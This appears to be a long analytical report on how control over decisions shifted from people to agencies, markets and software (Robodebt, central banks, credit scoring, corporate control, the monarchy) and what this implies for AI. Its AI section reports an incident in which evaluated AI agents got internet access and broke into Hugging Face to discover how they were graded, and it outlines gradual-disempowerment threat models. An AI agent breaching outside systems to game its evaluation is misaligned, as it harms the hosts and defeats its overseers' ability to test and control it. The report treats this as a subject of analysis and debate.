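The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. In March 2026 it found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It concluded that the other four, including Morrison and the head of DHS, had not engaged in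 corrupt conduct. It referred no one for prosecution, because a criminal court could not admit key statements made to the commission's investigators.

### Five years of objections

The first objections came from inside DHS. In July 2014 one of its lawyers worried that the debts might be inaccurate and suggested telling people of a "possible debt" without giving a figure. The official developing the idea replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing. Collins recalled that DHS and its lawyers eventually agreed that reviews and appeals would deal with wrong debts. In effect, they were relying on recipients to do a check that officers used to do before raising a debt.

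Recipients began complaining in large numbers soon after the online launch. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the main federation of welfare charities had explained the fault in averaging to the responsible minister. DHS paused the online system that month to make improvements, which shows it could stop the system. But the improvements dealt with how people used the system and left averaging in place.

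The Ombudsman was already investigating. DSS gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case for this. When he pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and claimed that DHS had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax data, though the plan had always let them do so. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

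Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, were meanwhile cancelling debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. DHS followed their order in each case but kept averaging in all the others. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, where the question could have been argued. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had no easy way to learn that someone had won with the same argument.

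In 2018 one such decision, which relied on an article by the law professor Terry Carney, led DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In draft advice that August, the firm said the law did not permit the method. DSS never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. After Madeleine Masterton brought the first case, DHS recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the lawsuit. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before that settlement became final, a minister announced that the government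 would stop raising debts on averages alone.

That was three years after the public outcry began. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry cites about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 afterwards, so about four-fifths came after the scheme's faults were widely known.

Few of the people who objected to the scheme had the power to stop it, and the people with that power were counting on the savings. The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, and he depended on the departments for information. A tribunal member could cancel only one debt at a time. A judge could settle the question for everyone, but DHS could try to end any lawsuit by giving up the debt, which cost little compared with losing the scheme. Complaints, the "fire alarms" of McCubbins and Schwartz's theory, did reach ministers, but the ministers defended the scheme and attacked the people complaining. Ministers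 could in practice have ended averaging at any time, so the software had not put the decision beyond their control.

### Refunds, settlements and a similar system in Michigan

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It valued the debts it was cancelling at A$1.751 billion in total. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, counts about 433,000 people with unlawful debts. In November 2020 the government settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led the claimants to seek more, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

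The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules that automated systems apply, publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, and legally requiring departments to help the Ombudsman. These changes would have made Robodebt harder to hide. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons governments adopt such schemes. The history supports him on this point, since the ministers who approved the plan had already read that it needed a new law.

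Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar change in October 2013, when it introduced software called MiDAS that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. Claimants' lawyers said that MiDAS also spread earnings evenly, but over the weeks of a quarter. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits. The agency later re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found 93% of them wrong. A wider review of findings up to August 2015, which Robert Charette described in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for another 22,589 in which staff had some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. Even with staff involved, the agency made nearly 10,000 wrong findings.

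## What the cases share and where they differ

The six transfers are easier to compare side by side. For each one, the table gives brief answers to the same four questions.

| Transfer | What moved, and how | Lines people proposed, and whether they held | Who could date the loss | What happened when someone tried to take the power back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American agencies | Rule-making, from Congress to agencies, statute by statute | "Intelligible principle": enforced only in 1935. Protection from firing: held for 90 years | Nobody with confidence. The justices still disagreed in 2026 | Congress closed or curbed some agencies. The President gained control of the FTC |
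| Central banks | Interest rates, from ministers to central banks, often on a known day | Inflation targets: moved in public. Ministers' reserve powers: untested | People at the time, for interest rates. Nobody, for the wider powers after 2008 | Succeeded in Turkey. Blocked so far in the United States |
| Savings rates and credit | Deposit rates, from officials to markets, one exemption at a time | Ceilings on rates: gave way | People at the time, roughly | Carter's credit controls lasted a few months |
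| Automated trading | Individual trades, from people to software | Limits on prices and orders: mostly held, after repairs | Historians, to within a few years | Officials paused markets and cancelled trades. Nobody restored the old trading floor |
| Credit scoring | Loan decisions, from loan officers to scores | Warning not to rely on scores alone: came too late | Historians, roughly | EU judges gave applicants new rights, but loan officers regained little |
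| Robodebt | Proof of a debt, from officials' enquiries to an averaging formula | Need for a new law: officials evaded it | Insiders at the time | Lawsuits ended it after four years |

### Steps, dates and deliberate choices

Historians can usually date the separate steps in a transfer. The FTC gained the power to seek injunctions in 1973, the Fed lifted its last ceiling on large certificates of deposit in May of that year, and Freddie Mac sent lenders its letter about credit scores in July 1995. The loss of effective control is much harder to date. Nobody can name the year in which Congress stopped steering the FTC, and Weingast and Moran would deny that it ever did. A step usually leaves a record because somebody has to sign or announce it, but effective control can fade without one, for instance when experienced underwriters retire and nobody trains replacements.

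Robodebt fits this pattern worst, because the step and the loss happened together. Once officials dropped the employer check in 2015, the government could demand money without evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight. But the loss was narrow, since ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time. Control over an agency or a market consists of many abilities that end at different times, while a single check can end in a day. Whether the step and the loss coincide may therefore depend more on the breadth of the power than on the kind of institution that receives it.

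Deliberate transfers of power are easier to date than those that built up gradually. Gordon Brown gave up control of British interest rates on 6 May 1997, but nobody decided that the Bank of England should combine that power with bond purchases on a scale that affects the government's budget. Even when a transfer is deliberate and announced, the change in who really decides can come earlier or later. The Fed and the Treasury announced their Accord on a known day in 1951, yet historians still disagree about how independent the Fed was over the next 28 years. The FTC's commissioners had lost their protection in practice months before the Supreme Court removed it in June 2026.

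### Lines that people could apply

People found a line easier to apply when it was stated as a quantity or a procedure. An exchange can tell whether the S&P 500 has fallen by 7%, and the British Treasury can count the 28 days after which an order to the Bank of England lapses. Judges, however, have to consider each bank separately to decide whether it "draws strongly" on a credit score. None of the six cases had a working rule that simply required people to stay "in control".

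A line that is easy to apply can still fail. Robodebt's designers faced about as clear a line as any in the table, because the departments had advised that the plan needed new legislation. Officials avoided it by leaving the averaging out of the Cabinet submission. A numerical line can also go out of date. Regulators first set the American market-wide trading halt in points on the Dow, so it became much easier to trigger as share prices rose.

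Someone also has to choose the number, and that choice can determine the answer in advance. Research on who controls large companies provides an unusually long record of this.

### Berle and Means and the 20% test

Shareholders delegate the running of a company to directors, whom they can vote out. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that this right had lost most of its force in the largest American companies. They relied heavily on Means's article *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

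Means defined control as the actual power to choose the board. A shareholder with a few hundred shares can ignore the annual election or sign a proxy, a form that lets a committee chosen by management vote on her behalf, so management can more or less appoint its own successors. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34% of it, and no director owned even 0.1%.

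Many companies had one large shareholder who owned far less than half, so Means needed a threshold for control. He admitted that the boundary of control is "never sharp except as it is made so by special definition". He set the threshold at roughly 20% of the votes, with exceptions for a few smaller holdings. He usually treated companies whose largest holding was between 5% and 20% as jointly controlled. He classed 44% of the 200 largest non-financial companies as controlled by their managers. Those companies held 58% of the group's wealth.

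The 20% test accounts for fewer of the management-controlled companies than these figures suggest. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, point out that only 21 companies qualified by meeting it directly. Berle and Means presumed that managers controlled some of the others. They also traced control through chains of companies. If a management-controlled company owned 30% of a second company, they counted the second as "ultimately" management-controlled, even though it had a dominant shareholder.

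A fight at Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929 tested who controlled the company. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes and had dominated it for years. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and the board backed him. Rockefeller had to canvass the other shareholders himself, and four days before the election both sides were claiming a majority. He won with 59% of all the votes. Means concluded that Rockefeller was in control, but doubted that someone with less money and prestige could have won with the same stake.

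The financier Clarence Mackay had less success at the telephone company AT&T. Between 1905 and 1907 he bought about 5% of its shares, four times the next largest holding, and argued that this entitled him to representation on the board. But control rested with the managers, according to Lipartito and Morii's *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*. The directors voted 36% of the stock through a trust agreement. A researcher who treated any 5% holding as control would wrongly conclude that Mackay controlled AT&T.

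Later researchers used 5%, and others used 10%. Cheffins and Bank collected their results, including those of Robert Larner; Jean-Marie Chevalier; Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb; and Yoser Gadhoum, Larry Lang and Leslie Young.

| Study | Companies | Holding needed for control | Companies without a controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berle and Means | 200 largest, 1929 | About 20% | 44% |
| Larner | 200 largest, 1963 | 10% | 85% |
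| Chevalier | 200 largest manufacturers, 1965 | 5%, with a seat on the board | 40% |
| Pedersen and Tabb | 597 large companies, 1970 | 5%, held by one party or by the managers together | 15% |
| Gadhoum, Lang and Young | 500 largest, 1996 | 20% | 86% |
| Gadhoum, Lang and Young | 500 largest, 1996 | 10% | 61% |
| Gadhoum, Lang and Young | 3,607 companies, 1996 | 20% | 72% |
| Gadhoum, Lang and Young | 3,607 companies, 1996 | 10% | 40% |

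Larner thought the shift of control to managers was "close to complete". Chevalier, using data from two years later, found that most large manufacturers had an owner with at least a dominant influence. They studied different groups of companies, so the threshold for control explains only part of the gap. The last four rows allow a cleaner comparison because they use one set of data. Most of the 3,607 companies had no controlling owner if control required 20% of the shares, but most had one if 10% was enough.

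Researchers can also disagree while looking at the same figures. A government committee found dominant shareholders in 118 of 176 large companies in 1938. Robert Gordon reviewed its evidence and thought a small, compact group controlled fewer than a third of them, partly because the committee had often combined the shares of separate families. Clifford Holderness read company filings for 1995 by hand and found that 96% of the companies in his sample had a shareholder with at least 5%. Marco Becht used a commercial database and found such a shareholder in just over half of a much larger group of companies. Holderness's sample could almost have been drawn from that group.

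Cheffins and Bank conclude that ownership and control never separated completely, but that the typical very large American company lacks a dominant shareholder. This seems right, and the 1996 figures for the 500 largest companies support it at both thresholds. Anyone who proposes a numerical line for control could likewise move the number and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Powers that nobody uses

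Rockefeller's control looked secure until Stewart refused to leave. The British monarchy has gone without a comparable test for much longer. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill passed by Parliament. In March 1708 she blocked a bill to organise the Scottish militia because a French invasion fleet was heading for Scotland and ministers feared the militia would be disloyal. She was following her ministers' advice, so even this refusal is poor evidence that she could have overruled them.

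William IV was the last British monarch to dismiss a government. In 1834 he removed Lord Melbourne, whose party had a majority in the House of Commons. The new Prime Minister, Robert Peel, called an election but did not win a majority. He resigned in April 1835, and the King had to take Melbourne back.

In 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in *The English Constitution* that the monarch had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He added that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. Yet Parliament had never abolished the monarch's power to refuse a bill or dismiss a ministry. The Institute for Government still lists the removal of ministers among the monarch's powers, but calls assent to bills a formality.

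None of these dates marks when the monarch lost control. A king in 1720 might have been able to refuse a bill, but he had little need to try because ministers who had his confidence could usually defeat an unwelcome bill in Parliament. Weingast and Moran interpreted the rarity of Congress's punishments of the FTC similarly. The date a power was last used is only the earliest date it could have lapsed, unless it had already become a formality by then.

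Lawyers still disagree about which powers the monarch retains. *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (Torrance, 2023), a briefing for members of Parliament, says the monarch must follow formal advice from ministers, but lists the dissolution of Parliament "in exceptional circumstances" among the powers the King exercises alone. *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State* (Blackburn, 2023) argues that the powers to dissolve Parliament, appoint a Prime Minister and assent to bills should be called "formal" or "ceremonial", because "reserve powers" is misleading. We would probably learn more about what the monarch can do from a serious conflict between King and ministers than from continued agreement.

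Australia had such a conflict in 1975. The Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam during a deadlock over the budget. Whitlam had a majority in the lower house and believed that Kerr had to act on his advice. But Kerr appointed Malcolm Fraser in his place, and Fraser won the election that followed by a landslide. Kerr succeeded in dismissing a government where William IV had failed in 1834, largely because voters supported the prime minister Kerr chose but not the one William had chosen.

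An unused power may therefore still work, but it is not safe to assume so, because the people who must obey may refuse, and those giving the order may have forgotten how to carry it out or never have learned. When President Carter's officials imposed credit controls in 1980, they had no earlier use to learn from, and borrowers' response surprised them. Nobody knows how investors would react if the British Treasury gave the Bank of England an order under section 19. Traders have much better reason to trust the market-wide halt, which worked in March 2020.

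David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws on the same history. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, he asked how kings with absolute power became figureheads, and worried that people could become a "useless head of state" of an economy run by machines.

### Taking a power back

Several of the transfers in the table were at least partly reversed. Congress abolished the ICC, the Australian government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and after about three years the Fed gave up the method it had adopted in October 1979. In other cases the power went to someone who had not held it before, so those strong enough to take a power from its current holder need not be the ones who originally gave it away. Congress had given the FTC its powers, but the Supreme Court's ruling put the President in charge of how the agency uses them. When European judges ruled on credit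 scores, they strengthened the rights of applicants rather than giving loan officers back their old influence over lending. In Britain, ministers now exercise many of the monarch's powers.

Savings rates fit worst here, because no single body holds the power to set them and could give it back. American officials no longer cap the rates, and banks and savers settle them between themselves. No government has seriously tried to restore the ceilings since 1986. Restoring them would now be expensive and unpopular, but that doesn't show that regulators could never do it. The same is true of the old trading floor. In both cases the point of no return is a guess, because the people who could test it see no reason to.

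### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, proposed a dilemma as a general explanation for why people act too late. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once they know enough, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that technologies become harder to control because people and firms come to depend on them and defend them.

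Savings rates support both halves fairly well. In 1970 the Fed lifted the rate ceiling on large short-term certificates. It could have restored the ceiling a year later with little trouble, but few people foresaw how fast money market funds would grow. By the end of the decade the effects were obvious, and the funds had given savers somewhere else to put their money. Credit scoring supports the second half. Lenders kept the right to decide without software, but many would now struggle to find enough people who could do the work.

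Robodebt contradicts both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Lawyers and officials had identified the fault in averaging before the first pilot, so ignorance was not the obstacle. Ministers could also have stopped the scheme late, as one eventually did with an announcement. Delay made stopping more expensive, because the government ended up owing more than A$1.3 billion in refunds and settlements. But in 2017 the government lacked the will to stop, which the dilemma doesn't cover. In Turkey, President Erdoğan took back control of interest rates quickly, 17 years after the central bank gained independence. Households later suffered high inflation, so the harm from taking back control need not deter the person who takes it.

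Automated trading falls somewhere in between. Regulators added price bands, order limits and kill switches after the damage was visible, and these have worked tolerably well without making trading much more expensive. But nobody has gone back to having a person consider each order. Limiting the harm from a delegated decision seems to be easier than returning the decision to people, and the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched, applies mainly to returning the decision.

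*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience with environmental regulation since the 1970s refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma. Regulators have often succeeded when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, a new kind of engine may still emit a known pollutant. Similarly, an exchange can use a price band to stop a fall without knowing which program caused it. Regulators have had more trouble with harms that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and the growth of money market funds was one such response.

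Collingridge also suggested ways around the dilemma, such as keeping several options available, making a system less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling think his readers neglect these suggestions. American mortgage lending did the opposite when much of the market came to follow standards set by two companies' software. The commission's 1972 proposal for a standby power over deposit rates was closer to his advice, but Congress did not keep such a power.

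### How the choice of cases affects the answer

This report includes all six cases because control seemed to move in them, so we cannot use them to estimate how often delegation leads to a loss of control. Historians rarely write about a legislature that delegates a task, checks the work every year and changes the terms when necessary. To estimate the frequency, a researcher would have to list delegations without regard to their outcome, such as every power that Congress delegated in 1970, and follow each one.

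The dates have a similar bias because severe failures are investigated more thoroughly. Investigators know when Robodebt's designers dropped the employer check because a Royal Commission could compel people to hand over emails. The SEC reconstructed Knight Capital's errors because they had done so much damage. If either system had failed less badly, there would be fewer records and the loss of oversight would look more gradual. Most of the evidence is also American, and all of it comes from places where researchers could get documents.

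Several transfers probably improved results, so a decline in oversight does not show that anyone was worse off. The car-finance company that took lending decisions away from its dealerships made more profitable loans. Ending the ceilings on deposit interest rates let small savers earn market rates. Freddie Mac's underwriters had been little better than chance at identifying bad loans, so losing that check did little harm.

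Harm can also occur while people are still in charge. Erdoğan was firmly in control of Turkish interest rates while inflation soared, and in Michigan staff had some part in thousands of wrong findings of fraud. To find out whether its software had caused harm, a bank would have to compare defaults and wrongful refusals before and after the change. Counting the files its officers still read would only measure how involved they were.

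## How far the cases apply to AI

People staffed every institution in the six cases, even where software made the decisions. Congress could pressure the FTC's commissioners, and Australian officials stopped averaging incomes when they were about to lose in court. AI systems could eventually do much of these people's work, and writers disagree about whether the history would then still be a useful guide.

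### States and corporations as artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people have lived with artificial decision-makers for centuries. He takes seriously Thomas Hobbes's 1651 description of the state as an artificial man. A state or a corporation consists of people, but its rules and routines limit what each of them can do independently. It can own property, make promises and outlive everyone in it. Smith writes in *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, that such bodies have ways of "thinking" that differ from an individual's. If so, the FTC and the Bank of England are forerunners of AI systems. Runciman also considers states and corporations the best available means of restraining AI, so he wants people to repair them first.

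Merion West's review of *The Handover* complains that Runciman ignores civil disobedience and protest. The omission matters here because officials can refuse orders and citizens can refuse to cooperate, so a state depends on its members' consent in a way that a computer system may not.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also stress continuity, but they deny that large AI models are agents. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), they compare the models with markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a bureaucracy reduces people's circumstances to categories on a form. A language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into something people can query. All three leave out detail, as Robodebt did when it replaced fortnightly earnings with an average. Societies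 made markets and bureaucracies tolerable through other institutions, such as fraud laws and appeal courts, and on this view AI needs similar ones.

This account fits a chatbot better than it fits the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks and choose many of the steps themselves. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the agents did this to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Runciman's comparison with corporations works better here, because employees sometimes meet a target in ways the owners never intended, which a market price cannot do.

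### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this history should reassure anyone, because every earlier institution needed people to keep it going. They describe two ways people keep an economy or a state roughly in line with what they want. People can use explicit powers, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and they also benefit from being needed. A government that lives on taxes has a reason to educate its people and keep them productive, and one that needs soldiers cannot treat the soldiers' families too badly. Firms pay workers, who spend their wages as customers. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms therefore mostly make things people want without anyone planning it.

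AI could undo this arrangement in several steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI systems, which work without rest and are easy to copy. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't.
2. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and employers stop teaching them, so fewer people could take the work back.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income, and households lose influence over what firms produce.
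4. Governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and use AI for policing, war and administration. They gain less from educating people, and they employ fewer soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.
5. People still have their votes and their right to strike, but ignoring them costs a government or an employer much less.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as companies and governments follow their existing incentives. Changes in one area can also weaken people's position in another. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Some remedies would also weaken people's position. If a government taxes AI companies to support displaced workers, it protects their incomes, but the workers then depend on government payments while the government no longer depends on their taxes.

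Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which people receive $60 billion. AI then raises output to $1,000 billion, of which people receive $100 billion. They are richer but relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen from 60% to 10% and they have much less say over what the economy does. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until everything people buy costs three times as much. Their $100 billion buys only what $33 billion used to, and many of them struggle to meet basic needs in a very wealthy economy. A state can go through the same stages. It might at first provide safe streets and honest officials to citizens whose votes change little, and later treat those citizens as a nuisance.

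Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because most people would live better than before. Wages might not reveal it either. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. The overall argument rests on theory and analogy, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the probability of the full sequence.

### Whether people would resist

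The sequence also assumes that nobody interrupts it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out feedback that slows it down. People form opinions about a technology, organise and fight over it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won contractual limits on its use. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

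His term *social singularity* refers to the point at which people's expectations about powerful AI change society enough to redirect its development. This could happen before anyone builds such AI. Events since the Hugging Face attack lend this idea some support. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier". *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general and four attorneys general acting individually. But inquiries don't guarantee a correction, as the years of complaints about Robodebt showed. Nguyen and colleagues also fear that investigators who talk about "rogue" agents will overlook the managers who decided how to build and test them.

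Jedlička's historical examples support Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than he acknowledges. The machine-breakers lost, and he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters did better largely because studios could not yet make their programmes without them. AI might remove that kind of dependence, so resistance has its best chance while employers and governments still need the people resisting. Jedlička concedes that a gradual slide could continue for a long time before any revolt. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape the next one.

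### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough to give people plenty of time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. AI models may improve quickly, but companies still have to turn them into useful products, and customers have to change how they work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

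Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control without reviewing every decision. They think such constant review turns reviewers into rubber stamps, so they prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what a system can access. A growing share of human work would then consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. The history of automated trading supports this part of their view. They cite the circuit breakers that followed the 2010 flash crash as an example of regulators responding to a new danger.

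Their position on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has shifted. In 2025 the technology publisher O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as expecting it to follow the usual slow pattern. In July 2026 he told a conference that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He told Persuasion that year that he expected the main effects to take "decades, not months or years" (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect AI to keep improving quickly (2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They now rest their case mainly on how slowly people and organisations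 change.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would have protected nobody. That is a gap in the case made by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than while companies develop it. The attack does support their emphasis on limiting what a system can access. But it counts against their prediction that market forces would be the main means of keeping AI under control, because one of the leading developers had failed to contain its own agents. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for a middle ground between specialists who treat such incidents as failures of computer security and those who treat them as failures to give AI the right goals.

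### Votes and laws, or being needed

These writers would disagree less if they knew why people kept control of institutions in the past. It may have been because people had explicit powers, such as votes, laws and courts, in which case societies can keep control of AI by protecting and using those powers. But if governments and companies listened to people mostly because they needed them, the same powers could become formalities, like the British monarch's assent to bills.

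The six cases cannot settle this, because the people in them had both kinds of influence throughout. American voters could elect a new Congress, and Congress also needed them to work and pay taxes. A better test would look at governments that need their people less. Kulveit and colleagues mention *rentier states*, which get much of their revenue from outside sources such as oil sales and so rely less on taxing their citizens.

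### Evidence from oil-rich states

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It compared the size of each country's oil exports relative to its economy with how democratic the country was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. Countries that depended more on oil were less democratic, even after Ross adjusted for income and several other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East.

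Ross tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. They closely match those that Kulveit and colleagues give for AI. The first is that oil revenue lets a government tax lightly and spend generously, so people demand less say. The second is that it pays for police and soldiers to suppress opposition. The third is that an economy built on oil moves fewer people into the industrial and service jobs where they tend to organise.

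A comparison between countries can mislead, however. Suppose country A exports oil and scores 2 for democracy, while country B has no oil and scores 7. If A also scored 2 before anyone found oil there, the 5-point gap may be due to something older than oil, such as how A's rulers came to power.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time. They assembled records that for some countries go back to 1800, and tested whether a country became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They found no sign that it did, and in some tests countries became more democratic as that income grew.

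This design can mislead too. A's score may have stayed at 2 only because oil kept its rulers in power. If similar countries without oil rose from 2 to 7 over the same period, oil kept A's score 5 points lower than it would have been, even though the score never changed. Haber and Menaldo knew about this problem and compared oil producers with neighbours that lacked oil, but their answer depends on choosing suitable neighbours.

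Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect depends on the period. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed the effect to change around 1980, oil did appear to hinder democracy in the later years. Kevin Tsui instead studied oil discoveries, which depend heavily on geology, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011). He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

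Menaldo remains sceptical. He argued in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that weak governments turn to oil because they are bad at raising other revenue, so their weakness explains both the oil and the lack of democracy. On balance the later research favours Ross, at least on dictatorships. *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark, covered 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on existing democracies.

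That result partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, since it suggests that governments that need their people less are under less pressure to grant them new powers. But people can evidently keep powers they already hold. Norway was a long-established democracy when it began producing oil in 1971, and it is still a democracy. Kuwait's record is more mixed. Its citizens pay no personal income tax, yet for decades they elected one of the strongest parliaments in the Gulf. In May 2024 the Emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

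AI could reduce a state's dependence on its people further than oil has. Even the richest oil states need soldiers, clerks and engineers, although many of these states hire foreigners for much of the work. Norwegians still staff their government and pay a large share of its taxes. AI might replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers together, which no country has experienced. Another difference is that profits from AI would go first to companies, whereas oil revenue helped rulers most once it went directly to the state. A government that taxes those companies could come to resemble an oil state, but one that fails to tax them might come to depend on them.

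### Speed, copying and breadth

Transfers to AI could happen faster than most of those in the six cases. American lenders took more than 40 years to go from the first commercial scorecard to handling two-thirds of mortgages with automated systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People sometimes correct mistakes quickly. Exchanges, for example, were preparing new limits on share prices two weeks after the flash crash. But Robodebt lasted four years. If an organisation can hand over most of a task in 15 months, a correction that takes four years may come after the people who used to do the task have left.

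Anthropic's figure is a limited measure of AI-led research. The company was reporting on itself, and a software company is among the easiest places to use AI. A share of code also doesn't show who decides what the code should do. Kapoor and colleagues tried to get closer to measuring that in two case studies, in which they gave AI agents open-ended AI research questions. The agents did the engineering, but expert reviewers rejected their papers. Two cases are very few, and newer models may do better. For now, AI seems much better at research tasks whose results a computer can check than at deciding which questions and answers matter.

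In the wider economy, many people can use AI while handing over little of their work. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and a poor guide to current use. Adoption can also jump when a company changes a default, without users having to learn anything or reorganise their work. In 2025 Narayanan pointed out that less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and less than 7% of paying users, had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day. OpenAI then began choosing the model for them automatically, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the shares had risen to 7% and 24% within days.

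Copying an AI system changes the effect of its errors. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same model and the same data, it is 1 in 20. The lenders make as many mistakes in both cases, but in the second the mistakes fall on the same people, who cannot get a loan from any of the three. Copying has a similar effect on disobedience. Some soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd even if others obey, whereas identical AI systems would probably all do the same thing. On the other hand, a developer who finds a fault can correct every copy at once, provided that it still controls them all, whereas Freddie Mac's underwriters could not all have been retrained at once.

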